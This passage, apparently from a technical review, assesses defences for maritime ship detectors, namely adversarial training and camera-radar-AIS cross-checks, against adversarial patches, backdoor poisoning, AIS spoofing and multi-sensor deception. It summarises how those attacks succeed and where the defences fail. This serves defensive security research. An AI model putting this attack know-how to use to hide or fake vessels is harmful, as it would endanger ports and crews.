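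A developer can train on more types of attack, but computing time limits how many. With a seven-step attack, the program processes each batch seven times to build the attack and once more to update the weights, so training takes roughly eight times as long. Stronger attacks take far longer to build. OSFD took Winter and colleagues 44 seconds per image on one graphics card, so attacking their training set of about 5,000 images once would take about 61 hours. Rebuilding the attacks in each of the 50 passes they used to train YOLOv3 would take more than 120 days, which is why a fixed batch of attacked images is appealing. *Object Detectors in the Open Environment* (2024), a survey, describes a method that needs less computation, in which one change to an image attacks every object in it at once.

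Adversarial training may also require a larger model. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against a strong attack sometimes assigned every image to the same class, even though ordinary training had made them accurate. This could be a problem for cameras and USVs that run small models for speed.

The average score can also hide differences in accuracy between classes. *A.I. Robustness* (2022), a review, cites studies in which adversarial training widened these differences. One of the studies found that giving some classes more weight during training harmed overall performance. A port would need to check the score for hostile boats separately, since they make up a tiny share of the training images and could become harder to detect even as the average improves.

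## How far adversarial training has worked on maritime systems

The best results for adversarial training come from everyday photographs and small single-subject images. Results on maritime data range from a slight improvement to an almost complete recovery, partly because researchers have measured different things. The Plymouth team (Walter and colleagues, 2025) retrained the camera detector of their uncrewed boat, Bauza, on images containing adversarial patches. Gao, Liu and colleagues attacked a detector of ships in radar images, then trained it on the attacked images (*SAR Image Ship Target Detection Adversarial Attack and Defence Generalization Research*, 2023). Li, Yu and colleagues rebuilt the attacks throughout training (*A SAR Ship Detection Method Based on Adversarial Training*, 2024). Ingle, Patil and Pawale proposed a different kind of defence (*A Robust Defense Mechanism Against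 Adversarial Attacks in Maritime Autonomous Ship*, 2025).

| Study | Data | Clean images, before and after | Attacked images, before and after | Attacks rebuilt for the defended model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walter and colleagues | Camera images from Bauza | Slight fall, no figure | Average confidence in false vessels 0.50, then 0.43 | Not stated |
| Gao and colleagues | SAR images | mAP 79.0%, then 79.0% to 84.6% | mAP 11.9% to 19.2%, then 95.9% to 96.8% | Not stated |
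| Li and colleagues | Three SAR collections | Average precision 0.74 to 0.89, then 0.89 to 0.93 | Not measured | No test under attack |
| Ingle and colleagues | Harbour videos and handwritten digits | 87.0% accuracy with the defence | 20.5% accuracy with the defence | Not stated |

### A small gain against patches

The Plymouth patches, built with full access to the camera's detector, made it report vessels that were not there. As a defence, Walter and colleagues created 197 patches, added them to the training images to make up about 10% of the set, and retrained the detector for 100 passes through the data.

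The correct confidence for a vessel that does not exist is 0, so the detector's error equals its confidence. Retraining lowered the mean squared error by about 22%, from 0.254 to 0.199. But the median confidence after retraining was still 0.44, above Bauza's threshold of 0.3, so at least half of the patches still produced a false vessel.

The results also became less consistent, with the gap between the highest and lowest confidence growing from 0.37 to 0.64. Since confidence cannot be below 0, at least one patch must still have scored 0.64 or more. Retraining seems to have weakened some patches considerably and others hardly at all.

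The paper does not state whether the team built the test patches against the original detector or the retrained one. If they reused old patches, an attacker who obtained the retrained model could probably attack it more effectively. If they built new ones, the small gain is stronger evidence for the defence, because it held against an attacker who knew the retrained model. The paper also does not report how much accuracy the detector lost on normal inputs after retraining. Its significance test for this experiment compares the undefended detector with the team's own sensor-fusion system and does not include the retrained detector.

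The experiment is weak evidence about full adversarial training, which regenerates the attacks as the model's weights change. Walter and colleagues used a fixed batch of attacked images, a very small detector and a single training setting, and they included the method mainly as a comparison for their own system. The share of attacked images may also have been too low, since Winter and colleagues found that lowering it weakened protection against an attack not used in training.

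The experiment also did not cover patches that hide a real vessel. The detector has to keep its confidence low to resist a false vessel but high to resist a hiding patch, so success at one does not guarantee success at the other.

The Plymouth team tried two simpler ways of hardening the detectors against the altered images of radar and AIS displays. Adding random noise to the images had almost no effect. JPEG compression worked better, but the median confidence in false vessels was still 0.40, and the results varied more than twice as much as without compression. Compression can also erase a distant boat, which Walter and colleagues consider a much bigger problem than adversarial attacks because it affects ordinary detection every day.

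### High scores on attacked radar images

Gao and colleagues report a far better result on SSDD, a public collection of 1,160 SAR images containing 2,456 ships. Their detector reached a mean average precision of 97.9% on clean images, and random noise reduced this only to 93.6%. The fast gradient sign method reduced it to 19.2%, and their own attack, which combines gradient steps with noise similar to a radar's background noise, reduced it to 11.9%.

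The team then added attacked images to the training data. Afterwards the detector scored between 95.9% and 96.8% on attacked images, depending on the attack, which was within two percentage points of its original score on clean images.

Gao and colleagues describe their attack partly as tampering with training data, but in their formulas the attack alters an image to raise a trained model's loss. This makes it an adversarial-input attack, so the result is not evidence that the defence works against poisoning.

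If the scores reflect real robustness, adversarial training has almost solved the problem of altered pixels in this collection. That would be surprising, because even the best networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, are far less robust. Ships in open water appear as bright marks on a dark background and may be easier to protect, as handwritten digits are.

The retrained detector may have scored well because the attack images, built for the original detector, no longer worked against it, rather than because it had become robust. Gao and colleagues do not report rebuilding the attacks for the retrained detector, or testing a detector trained on one attack against a different one. The retrained detector also scored higher on attacked images than the original had on images with random noise, as would be expected if the old attacks now had little more effect than noise.

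A second experiment does not show how well the detector handles attacked images it never trained on after defence training. The team trained on half of the images, tested on 20% and set the remaining 30% aside. Before defence training, scores under attack ranged from 6.4% to 12.4%, but the team reports only scores on clean images afterwards. This omission matters because resistance to attack can fail to carry over to new images, as Schmidt and colleagues found on CIFAR-10.

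### Better detection of ordinary ships

Adversarial training may be worthwhile even if nobody attacks the system. When Gao and colleagues trained on their own attack, the score on clean, held-out images rose from 79.0% to 84.6%, while training on fast gradient sign images left it unchanged. The benefit probably came from the added noise, which resembles what a real radar produces. SAR images also contain noise that grows with the brightness of the echo, which Gao and colleagues did not include.

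Li and colleagues provide broader evidence. They treat the problem as a shortage of data and use attacked images as extra training examples. Their program attacks each image several times in succession, using the larger of the detector's location loss and class loss. It then adjusts the detector's weights using an average over those steps, so the steps that build the attack also help train the detector.

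They tested this on four detectors and three SAR collections. They measured average precision, counting a box as correct if it overlapped the true one by at least half. Averaged over the four detectors, the score rose from 0.89 to 0.93 on SSDD, from 0.85 to 0.93 on SAR-Ship-Dataset and from 0.74 to 0.89 on AIR-SARShip, which has only 21 large images. A YOLOv3 detector on AIR-SARShip improved the most, from 0.46 to 0.73.

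The larger gains claimed in the abstract, of 8, 10 and 17 percentage points, are measured against the average of eight other ways of varying training images, several of which made the detectors worse. One of the eight, which blends pairs of images, scored 0.97 with one detector on SSDD, compared with 0.95 for adversarial training. Adversarial training without the team's refinements averaged 0.88 on SSDD, slightly below ordinary training.

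These gains fit the finding by Tsipras and colleagues that adversarial training can improve clean accuracy when the training set is small. The slight loss at Plymouth does not contradict this, because patches alter an image differently from faint changes to every pixel.

Li and colleagues never attacked the finished detectors, so their paper does not show that adversarial training made them resistant. Many detectors rescale their features to a standard average and spread, using statistics gathered in training, and attacked images shift those statistics. The team therefore kept separate statistics for clean and attacked images during training, but used only the clean ones afterwards. This makes sense for improving everyday detection, but it may reduce resistance to attacks, because attacked images would be rescaled using statistics meant for clean ones.

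### An alternative to training on attacks

Ingle and colleagues argue that adversarial training is too static to handle changing conditions at sea and attackers who adapt. Their alternative compresses each input into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs it, and a poor reconstruction suggests tampering. A second component uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, to adjust how the system classifies inputs.

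Ingle and colleagues report an accuracy of 87.0% on clean inputs and 20.5% on attacked ones. The system was therefore wrong on roughly four in five attacked inputs, although they present this result as strong resistance.

The paper does not show that its proposed method beats adversarial training. Its comparison table lists four "defense methods", but all four are attacks, among them the fast gradient sign method. The scores for these rows also differ between two tables, and the proposed method has the best F1 score in one but falls behind the fast gradient sign row in the other. It is also unclear which data the paper used. It describes its maritime dataset as more than two million vessel movements in one place and as video in another, and then describes experiments on handwritten digits.

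It also reports that the defended model mistook 20.7% of rafts for boats. The team's paper on poisoning gives the same figure for a model they had attacked. The study can't support a conclusion about how well any defence works at sea.

### Patches, echoes, disguise and false reports

Even a reliable defence against faint pixel changes would not stop most practical attacks. Reifschneider's summary of the closest earlier work lists retraining as a defence for SAR ship detectors, but lists no defence against patches on ships in overhead optical images.

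Gao and colleagues trained a detector for radar satellite images against changes to the finished image. They did not test it on changes to the radar echoes, which an attacker could cause without breaking into the system.

Adversarial training does not address disguise when a real fishing boat carries out the attack, because the detector's label is already correct and the training would only reinforce it. A developer could photograph converted boats and label them as hostile. This might help detect poorly converted boats, but it is ordinary data collection rather than adversarial training, and it fails when the disguised boat looks the same as an innocent one.

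The same problem arises with false AIS reports. Walter and colleagues ran a detector on Bauza's AIS display, so false reports reached an image model. When they added a single false AIS or radar contact, the average confidence in it was 0.71. The detection was correct, because a ship's symbol was on the screen. To train a detector to reject false contacts, a developer would have to label some symbols as ships and identical ones as nothing. Walter and colleagues therefore call adversarial training ineffective against this kind of spoofing and did not test it for that purpose.

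A model that checks AIS tracks may be able to detect a false track if it contains an impossible turn or speed. But if an attacker invents a track that a real ship could have sailed, training the model to flag it would also make the model flag ships that report their true positions on similar voyages.

Better training might help the detector find some of the boats that Reifschneider's patches hid, but a port with radar would already be tracking them. The patches never made a hostile boat look harmless to the detector, so adversarial training had no such failure to correct.

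### Why a backdoor may survive, or grow stronger

Adversarial training is not designed to remove backdoors. Walter and colleagues excluded poisoning from their 2025 experiments, and the radar studies did not plant a trigger in a detector before retraining it. The interaction between adversarial training and backdoors therefore has to be inferred from how each works, and it seems to depend on whether the trigger is conspicuous or faint.

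In the earlier hypothetical dataset of 10,000 images, 100 carry a trigger and a false label. Adversarial training uses the labels as given. For each of those 100 images, the program searches for small changes that push the model away from the false label, then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the false label anyway. If the trigger is conspicuous, like the printed pattern in the Plymouth backdoor test, this could make the backdoor more reliable, because the model learns to respond to the pattern despite small changes to the image.

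Adversarial training may work better against a faint trigger. If the trigger fits within the limit on pixel changes, the program can find it while searching for the most damaging change to a clean image, then train the model to give the correct label with the trigger present. It can do this with any of the 9,900 clean images, while only 100 images are poisoned, so the backdoor should weaken.

Similar reasoning applies to clean-label poisoning, which relies on faint changes having a large effect on the model's features. A model that has learned to ignore such changes should be harder to poison in this way. Adversarial training might therefore protect a ship detector against the kind of attack that Lee and Lee tried, but this needs an experiment, because the poison and the defence would each have to work on the same detector.

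Adversarial retraining is not a reliable way to remove a suspected backdoor. Fine-tuning on clean images does not reliably remove one, and there is no clear reason to expect that adding adversarial images would work better against a conspicuous trigger. If the poisoned images are still in the dataset, retraining teaches the model the backdoor again.

### What defenders could still try

The maritime experiments have not given adversarial training a fair test. Li et al. rebuilt the attacks during training but did not measure the model's resistance to attack. Walter et al. and Gao et al. measured resistance but do not report rebuilding the attacks. A fair test would do both, try new patches built to attack the finished model, and count how many vessels disappear from the detections or falsely appear in them, instead of averaging confidence scores.

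Computing time need not prevent this. The Plymouth training set must have held about 2,000 images, since 197 patches made up roughly a tenth of it. Rebuilding a ten-step attack on every image would take about 11 times as much computation as ordinary training. If each step averaged over four sets of viewing conditions, as for Reifschneider's patches, it would take about 41 times as much. Even that is probably manageable for a detector as small as Plymouth's. However, ten steps may be too few to build a strong patch, and large satellite images would need far more computation.

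Developers can also train detectors on a wider range of attacks, as Winter and colleagues did with everyday photographs. For maritime systems, these could include patches that hide vessels, patches that make the detector report vessels that aren't there, and faint changes to the whole image. Developers could also simulate glare, spray and rough sea in training, as Reifschneider did when building his patches. Training on a wider range makes it less likely that an attacker can defeat the detector simply by switching methods, but it covers only attacks that the developer can simulate.

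More data would probably help too, and not all of it needs labels. Satellites and harbour cameras record ordinary ships in large numbers, but a year of unlabelled video from a peaceful port might not contain a single hostile uncrewed boat. The extra images would therefore mostly help the detector resist attacks that hide or mislabel ordinary traffic.

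## The case for checking one sensor against another

An adversarial patch may hide a boat from a camera, but it does not change the boat's radar echo. A false AIS report puts a ship on the chart where there is none. A system that compares the sensors can detect such conflicts without identifying the attack. Avoiding a conflict is much harder than fooling one model, because the attacker has to keep camera, radar and AIS in agreement on a vessel's position, size and type as it moves.

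The approach works only if the sensors fail for different reasons. Suppose a camera misses 30% of approaching boats and a radar misses 10%. If the failures are independent, both sensors miss only 3% of boats. But if the camera also misses every boat that the radar misses, perhaps because those boats sit low in a rough sea, 10% go undetected, the same as with the radar alone.

### Blending sensors is not comparing them

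Having several sensors does not provide this protection by itself. Many systems feed camera and radar data into a single model, which combines them into one output with no indication of whether they disagreed. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five such models built for cars, two of which detect objects. Moderate blurring of the camera images reduced both detectors' mean average precision by about a quarter, although the radar data were intact. Deleting 70% of the radar measurements reduced it by only about 3%.

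These detectors typically find objects in the camera image first, then keep only the radar measurements that match them. If the camera misses an object, the model discards the measurements that could have revealed it. Zhou and colleagues tested blur and lens distortion on road scenes, not adversarial patches, so their percentages do not apply to ships, but a maritime system with the same design would have the same weakness. Zhou and colleagues recommend checking explicitly whether the sensors agree.

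### How the Plymouth system scores a contact

Walter and colleagues built such a check for the uncrewed boat Bauza and called it Data Fusion Cyber Resilience. The boat's camera, radar and AIS detectors each produce a list of contacts, which are the objects they have found, with a confidence for each. The system then puts every contact through three checks:

1. **Other sensors.** Have the other sensors that ought to detect this object done so?
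2. **Position.** Are the matching contacts in the same place? The system uses a 3-by-3 matrix, called a homography, to convert a position on the radar screen into a position in the camera image. The conversion is inexact, so the system treats a match as less likely the farther apart the two positions are.
3. **Size.** Do the length and width in the AIS message fit the size of the radar mark? A small trained classifier decides whether the combination is plausible.

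Each check raises the confidence by a fixed amount if the contact passes and lowers it by the same amount if it fails:

- score = detector's confidence ± a ± b ± c, kept between 0 and 1

The team added the size check after attacking an earlier design. They found that false AIS messages could fool a basic fusion system if a small real object, such as a buoy, produced matching detections on the other sensors.

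Take a false AIS report of an oil tanker, which the AIS detector finds with a confidence of 0.7. Let every step be 0.3, a figure that Walter and colleagues give as an example. The table follows the score when the reported position is empty water, and when a buoy happens to be there and radar detects it:

| Stage | Empty water | Buoy at the position |
|---|---|---|
| AIS detector | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Other sensors | fails: 0.4 | passes: 1.0 |
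| Position | fails: 0.1 | passes: 1.0 (already at the maximum) |
| Size | fails: 0 (cannot go lower) | fails: 0.7 |

Over empty water, the false tanker disappears. With the buoy, the size check finds that the radar mark is too small for a tanker, but the score only returns to where it started. If the program adds up all the steps before limiting the result to 1, the tanker finishes with a score of 1.0. The paper gives both calculations without noting that their results can differ. The system allows developers to correct this by penalising a size mismatch much more heavily than the other failures.

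The system does not delete a contact with a low score. It displays the score to the remote operator, who decides whether to investigate.

### What the Plymouth tests measured

The attacks in these tests all made Bauza's detectors report objects that did not exist. The table gives the mean squared error, for which 0 is ideal:

| What was false | Without cross-checks | With cross-checks |
|---|---|---|
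| A vessel produced by a camera patch | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Contacts produced by altering the AIS and radar images | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| One false AIS or radar contact | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| Three false contacts | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Five false contacts | 0.62 | 0.44 |

Cross-checking did far better against the patch than adversarial training, which only reduced the error to 0.20. But this is the easiest case for a cross-check, because the attacker fooled only the camera. No radar or AIS contact confirmed the false vessel, so the system reduced its score to zero every time.

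The protection was much weaker with three false contacts. The median confidence in them was 0.77, well above Bauza's threshold of 0.3. Walter and colleagues argue that extra contacts make the system's checks more effective by giving it more information. This fits the improvement from three contacts to five but not the sharp deterioration from one to three. A more likely explanation for the deterioration is that several false AIS and radar contacts may lie close enough together to confirm each other, whereas a lone false contact has nothing to confirm it. The experiment did not separate these effects.

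The same weakness may explain the result for altered images, where one attack changed the AIS and radar displays together. JPEG compression did better there, with an error of 0.20 against 0.32, although it can erase distant boats. Compression removes some of the alteration before the detectors run. A cross-check can only compare the detectors' outputs, and in this test both displays contained false contacts.

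Bauza's computer also combines the three inputs into a single picture before the detectors process it. The sensors on the mast are independent, but anyone who can alter that picture can alter the data from all three at once. Sending each sensor's data to the comparison by a separate route would preserve more of the independence the method relies on.

The cross-checks also improved results on ordinary scenes. Across 300 of them, the error for real contacts fell from 0.17 to 0.12 because confidence rose for vessels that several sensors detected. But the gap between the smallest and largest errors grew from 0.62 to 0.77. The largest error was therefore at least 0.77, which means that confidence in at least one real contact fell to 0.23 or lower, below the threshold.

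### A real boat that only one sensor detects

A low score for an unconfirmed contact is right if the contact is false, but a real boat can also go unconfirmed. Suppose a small wooden boat with no AIS approaches, and its echo is too weak for the radar to distinguish from the waves. The camera detects it with a confidence of 0.6. If the system counts the missing radar contact as a failed check and subtracts 0.3 each time, the score falls to 0.3 after one check and 0 after two. The system then treats the real boat like a false vessel produced by a patch, because the evidence is the same.

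The Plymouth system is supposed to count a missing match against a detection only if another sensor should also have detected the object. It discounted the false vessels created by the patches because they looked large and close enough for radar to detect. Exempting small boats from the check would stop the system from discounting the wooden boat, but it would also let false small boats through. Without further evidence from a sensor, even better software would leave a developer to choose between discounting real small boats and accepting false ones.

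A patch that hides a vessel creates a different problem. If the camera misses a real boat that radar tracks correctly, the radar contact lacks confirmation from the camera, and from AIS if the boat carries none. A score of this kind could therefore fall when the contact ought to cause concern. Walter and colleagues suggest that their method could help against patches that hide vessels, but they did not test this.

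A radar presence check instead raises an alarm whenever radar has a track and the camera has no matching detection, so it treats disagreement as a possible threat rather than a reason for doubt. This rule is safer for a port guarding against attack, but a lower score may make more sense for a USV that must not swerve at every false contact.

Reifschneider assumes that a port has a presence check and that the check covers boats hidden by patches, which is reasonable if the radar reliably tracks them. He did not measure how often such a check would raise false alarms. Waves can produce radar tracks where there is no boat, and a camera sometimes misses ordinary boats. If the camera missed 5% of 200 boats throughout their approach, the presence check would raise 10 false alarms from that cause alone.

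### Does the boat move like the type it appears to be?

A presence check cannot catch a disguised boat, because radar and camera both detect it. The alternative is to check whether the boat moves as the type of vessel reported by the camera normally would. Reifschneider took this idea from PercepGuard, a defence for self-driving cars that compares an object's label with its movement across the camera image. There, an attack on the camera can corrupt both the label and the movement. His version takes the movement from radar, so a boat that looks like a pleasure craft must also move like one to pass the check.

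He had no recordings of hostile boats to learn from, so he used a week of AIS tracks from the United States coast in June 2023 to establish how harmless vessels of each type usually move near a protected site. An alert means that a vessel's movement is outside the normal range for its type. He set the limits without using any attack tracks, so that about 5% of harmless approaches in a separate set would exceed them.

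His test approaches began with a recorded harmless voyage and ended in a simulated attack run at constant speed. The recording supplied natural irregularities, while the simulation let him change one factor at a time. Because the recorded voyage was harmless, any alert during it had to be a false alarm.

He compared checks on two measures, the boat's speed and its closing rate, which is how quickly it nears the site. The speed check has to tolerate 20 knots because many motorboats pass a port that fast, but far fewer head straight for a protected berth at that speed. On direct runs at 15 to 20 knots by boats labelled as recreational, starting within four nautical miles, the closing-rate check flagged 94% to 95% and the speed check flagged 12%. In most of the runs that the speed check flagged, the real vessel would have set off a false alarm anyway.

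More complex statistical models did worse. The best of them flagged about 80% of the same runs, and several flagged 15% or fewer. These models weigh many features of a track together, and a direct run may look ordinary in most of them. The simple check uses only the feature that makes the run dangerous.

Most of the check's ability to detect attacks came from the radar, not the camera's label. When Reifschneider used one closing-rate limit for every type of vessel, detection fell only to about 91% at 15 knots and 90% at 20. The label did help prevent false alarms for ferries, which routinely approach their berths fast. With a shared limit, the check wrongly flagged 12 of 151 ferry approaches, and its overall false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 5.1%.

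Detection is only useful if it comes early enough. For a set of mostly faster runs that began within four nautical miles, the defender had a median of 2.3 minutes of warning. Direct runs at 15 to 20 knots that began farther out gave 15 to 21 minutes. Less direct approaches can reduce detection, warning time or both. Using the two checks together covers some, but not all, of these cases.

The percentages come from simulation, so they are not estimates of what a port would achieve. The simulated boats changed speed instantly, and the simulation used AIS reports in place of radar measurements. A real radar produces noisy tracks that sometimes break off, and in a crowded channel software may pair a track with the wrong boat in the camera image. The check would then compare one boat's motion with another boat's label. The simulated attacks also reused a small number of real voyages, so a hundred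 runs provide less evidence than a hundred unrelated vessels would.

### Ten alerts a day

Reifschneider counted an alert from either check and found false alarms on 37 of 757 harmless approaches, or 4.9%. At that rate, a port with 200 approaches a day would get about 10 false alerts each day. If it suffered one attack in a year, its staff would deal with roughly 3,600 false alerts and one real one.

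The false alarm rate varied widely by type of vessel. Recreational craft caused 31 of the 37 false alarms, and the checks flagged 12.3% of their approaches, compared with about 1.2% for all other vessels. If 150 of the 200 approaches on a summer Saturday were by recreational craft, the port could expect about 19 false alerts, most of them probably in daylight. The port cannot ignore alerts about recreational craft, because a fast hostile boat is most likely to pass for one.

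Vessels that come close to the site may cause even more false alarms. The recorded approaches used for the simulated attacks came closer than most, and the closing-rate check raised a false alarm on 31% of them. Recreational craft made most of these approaches, so this rate does not apply to cargo ships, but it suggests that a site beside a marina would see far more alerts than one on a quiet commercial quay.

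The calculation also leaves out small boats that do not transmit AIS, because they were not in the data. A port's radar would track many of them, so there would be more approaches than an AIS count includes. That would mean more false alarms, even if the false-alarm rate for these boats were the same.

Ten or even 19 alerts a day may be acceptable if an operator can dismiss each one by looking at a camera for a few seconds. They are a much greater burden if each requires a patrol boat. Operators who have dismissed thousands of false alerts may also dismiss a real one. Reifschneider proposes experiments to find out whether the alerts help operators or wear them out. He presents the checks as a way to decide which boats to look at first, and advises against using them to stop boats automatically.

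### When sensors fail together

Interference with satellite navigation can cause many false alarms in a cross-check, just as it can in a model that checks AIS tracks. Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, analysed AIS reports from more than 367,000 vessels over about ten weeks. They found 31 areas where ships persistently reported impossible movements, and strong evidence of satellite-navigation spoofing in at least 22 of them. In such an area, radar and AIS can disagree about ships that aren't falsifying their reports, and a system that treats disagreement as suspicious might flag much of the traffic.

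Their method looks for neighbouring ships that report impossible motion at the same time. A port that sees this pattern could respond by no longer comparing AIS with radar and relying on radar and cameras instead. The test needs care, because bad data can resemble interference. *SeaSpoofFinder* (2026), which describes a prototype detection tool, reports that the tool's rules also flagged events around Amsterdam and Stockholm that may have been data faults. Suspending the comparison also makes it easier for a ship to send false AIS data undetected.

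Checking one sensor against another is harder on an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) than on shore. A shore radar has a fixed, known position, but a USV usually gets its position from satellites and needs it to put radar contacts and AIS reports on the same chart. If interference shifts that position, the USV will plot correct radar contacts in the wrong place. Sensors that seem independent can therefore depend on the same satellite signal.

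Both the Plymouth system and Reifschneider's check assume that an attacker cannot easily falsify radar. Creating a convincing false echo is difficult, but an attacker who breaks into the ship's network may be able to alter the radar data instead. Longo, Russo and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking (and defending) the Maritime Radar System*, altered the data shown on a ship's radar in a simulation and found the attacks feasible and hard to detect. They also built a detector for anomalies in the radar picture, which worked in their simulation. *Maritime Cybersecurity* (2024), a review, covers further research on false radar echoes and on tampering with radar data. Radar is still the best independent check a port has, provided that the port protects the connection between the antenna and the software.

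### Deceiving several sensors at once

The claim that consistency between sensors is hard to fake has been tested more in driving research than in maritime research, and the driving results are not reassuring. Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, digitally altered camera and lidar data so that both contained the same invented object, and a car's detector accepted it in 85.5% of 400 attempts. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes an attack that used a single object to target camera, lidar and radar together.

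The researchers edited the data directly and did not build the physical attack, so the 85.5% shows what can happen once the data agree but doesn't measure how hard it is to make them agree. A false ship would also have to stay convincing for longer than an obstacle that only needs to make a car brake. A port may track a vessel's approach for half an hour, and the false ship's apparent size, bearing and speed would have to change consistently throughout.

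Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on road vehicles' perception and found that only a few examined the step that combines the sensors' data. They warn that attackers could also target the rules for reconciling the sensors. The Plymouth score illustrates this risk, because its result for the tanker with a buoy depended on how much weight a developer gave each check.

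The cheapest way to make all the sensors agree is still to use a real vessel, such as a converted fishing boat, which returns the right echo and can truthfully broadcast its own dimensions. Comparing the sensors may reveal no conflict until the boat behaves unusually.

### What cross-checks cost, and where adversarial training still helps

The cross-checks seem to add little computing time. On a powerful laptop-class processor and graphics card, the Plymouth system took 0.28 seconds on average to produce its results, compared with 0.10 seconds for the detectors without cross-checks. Walter and colleagues had not optimised the program. The extra delay of about a fifth of a second hardly matters to a port, although a small USV with a weaker computer might struggle. The larger expenses are likely to be radar coverage, keeping the cameras aligned with it, and people to answer the alerts.

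Ports that already have radar and cameras have good reason to start with cross-checks between sensors. These checks can expose both false AIS reports and adversarial patches without separate training for each, and a check on motion can catch some disguised boats that adversarial training cannot address. Cross-checks might also limit the damage from a backdoor. Walter and colleagues argue that if a poisoned camera model labelled a buoy as a tanker, the small radar echo would reveal the error, but they did not test poisoning.

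But the usefulness of a cross-check depends on how reliable the detections are. Each time the camera misses a vessel for ordinary reasons, its output conflicts with radar, and if this happens often, operators learn to disregard other conflicts too. A more robust camera detector would miss fewer vessels, so the remaining conflicts would deserve more attention. It would also help when radar cannot pick out a small boat and only the camera can.

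Adversarial training can complement cross-checks, as long as it does not make the detector miss more ordinary boats. Walter and colleagues expect that combining their system with existing defences would improve it further, but they tested each defence separately. A useful experiment would add the same cross-checks to an ordinary detector and an adversarially trained one, then compare how many attacks each caught and how many false alerts each raised.

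Satellite monitoring allows fewer defences, because the image may be the only observation of a small boat. If an altered image hides the boat, there is no detection to match and no AIS report showing that the boat is there, so any protection has to come from the detector itself.

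## Why scarce maritime data makes the risk hard to measure

To decide whether to spend money on a more robust detector or on comparing sensors, a port needs to know how often each attack would succeed against the system it uses. Nobody can yet give that figure. Miller and colleagues counted 21 publications on AI in maritime cybersecurity for 2015 and 167 for 2023, but researchers lack labelled images of rare vessels, recordings of real attacks, access to systems in service, and reports of incidents.

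### Plenty of cargo ships, few hostile boats

Public collections of ship images have grown quickly. *WUTDet* (Liang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) contains 100,576 camera images, and *VesselBench-800K* (Hong, Li and Chanussot, 2026) contains 800,000 satellite and aerial images showing about 1.36 million vessels. But both put every vessel in a single class. Liang and colleagues reason that a ship has to avoid other ships whatever their type, and that distant vessels are too small to classify reliably. A single class makes sense for preventing collisions, but it doesn't help a port that has to tell a fishing boat from a hostile craft.

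Collections that record vessel types tend to be lopsided. According to *A Survey on SAR ship classification using Deep Learning* (2025), cargo ships make up 61% of the 34,528 vessels in OpenSARShip, a radar collection with 16 types. A model that labelled every ship in this collection "cargo" would be right 61% of the time. For shore cameras, *Real-time Ship Recognition and Georeferencing for the Improvement of Maritime Situational Awareness* (2024) reports that accessible collections lack variety in ship types.

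Reifschneider merged four public image collections for his port-defence experiment, then had to search the web for pictures of hostile USVs. He found 261, which brought the total to 25,262 images. The combined set shows 300 hostile craft among 71,501 labelled vessels, or 0.4%. The collections label speedboats only in images taken from other boats, so he could not test whether a shore camera recognises them, although they are the type that a fast attacker would most plausibly imitate.

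AIS data are far more plentiful. The Danish archive for 2024, described in *STCAD* (2026), holds about 6.89 billion messages from 38,026 vessels. Only 1,632 of these are fishing vessels, and 8,170 have another type or none. The archive covers Danish waters and does not include boats that do not transmit.

| Collection | Sensor | Size | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRSC2016 | Overhead optical | 1,061 images, 2,976 ships | Few images |
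| SeaShips | Shore cameras | 7,000 public images | Six types; only 15 of 9,221 ships appear small |
| Singapore Maritime Dataset | Cameras on shore and ships | 20,367 frames | One region; little bad weather |
| WUTDet | Ship's camera | 100,576 images | One region, one class |
| SSDD | SAR | 1,160 images, 2,456 ships | Few images, no vessel types |
| OpenSARShip | SAR | 34,528 vessels | Mostly cargo ships; coarse images |
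| VesselBench-800K | Optical and SAR | 800,000 images | One class; about 90% of the SAR images are synthetic |
| Danish AIS archive, 2024 | AIS | 6.89 billion messages | One country's waters; no silent boats |

Papers even report different sizes for some of these datasets. Liu and colleagues count 1,061 images in HRSC2016, and Hong and colleagues count 1,680. Both give 2,976 ships, so the larger image count probably includes images without labels.

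Even a large image collection can cover a narrow range of places and conditions. All the WUTDet images come from the waters around Zhoushan in China, and a camera on one supply vessel took most of them over three months. WUTDet's validation and test images include 3,380 in fog but only 694 in rain and 578 in low light. *Inland Waterway Object Detection in Multi-environment* (2025) criticises the Singapore collection for its poor coverage of difficult weather.

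Scores for bad weather can also be misleading. Liang and colleagues write that fog made every model worse, but their best detector scored 72.9% in fog and 71.9% in normal conditions. This is probably because people can only label the ships they can see. The fog images average 2.9 labelled ships each, compared with 4.0 in normal conditions. If fog hid a distant boat from both the labellers and the detector, the test did not count it as a miss.

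### Attacks, systems and incidents that nobody can study

No recorded track of a real USV attack is public, so Reifschneider had to simulate the part of each approach that mattered most. Data on less violent behaviour is also scarce. *Redefining Maritime Anomaly Detection via Equation-Grounded Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) identifies the lack of public AIS data with labelled anomalies as a fundamental problem. Experts can label suspicious voyages by hand, but this is expensive and they may disagree about what counts as suspicious.

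Access to working systems is just as limited. Reifschneider trained open-source detectors to stand in for commercial shore cameras. Walter and colleagues tested a prototype that their own university operates. The Skylight satellite models are an exception because anyone can download them, but Liu and colleagues trained their own detectors, as did the teams that attacked radar images.

Reifschneider published his evaluation code and results but withheld the trained detectors and detailed patches to avoid helping attackers. The precaution is reasonable, but it prevents other teams from repeating exactly the same test, which makes the risk even harder to measure.

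Incident reports are the weakest source. *Artificial Intelligence in Maritime Cybersecurity* (Cichocki, 2025), an overview that shares its main title with the review by Miller and colleagues, cites a count by the communications company Marlink of 9 billion "cybersecurity events" on 1,998 vessels in half a year. That is about 24,000 per vessel per day, so the total cannot be a count of serious attacks. Cichocki also cites the grounding of the container ship MSC Antonia off Saudi Arabia, reportedly after someone falsified its satellite-navigation position. Neither example shows how often anyone attacks an AI model.

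Walter and colleagues mention a survey of AI operators suggesting that attacks on AI models may already have happened outside the laboratory, though the survey was not about shipping. An attack at sea could easily go unrecorded, because a detector that misses a boat raises no alert and the operator may never learn it was there. Even if the boat is found later, an investigator would need the original image to judge whether a patch, glare or ordinary error caused the miss.

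### What 33 images can show

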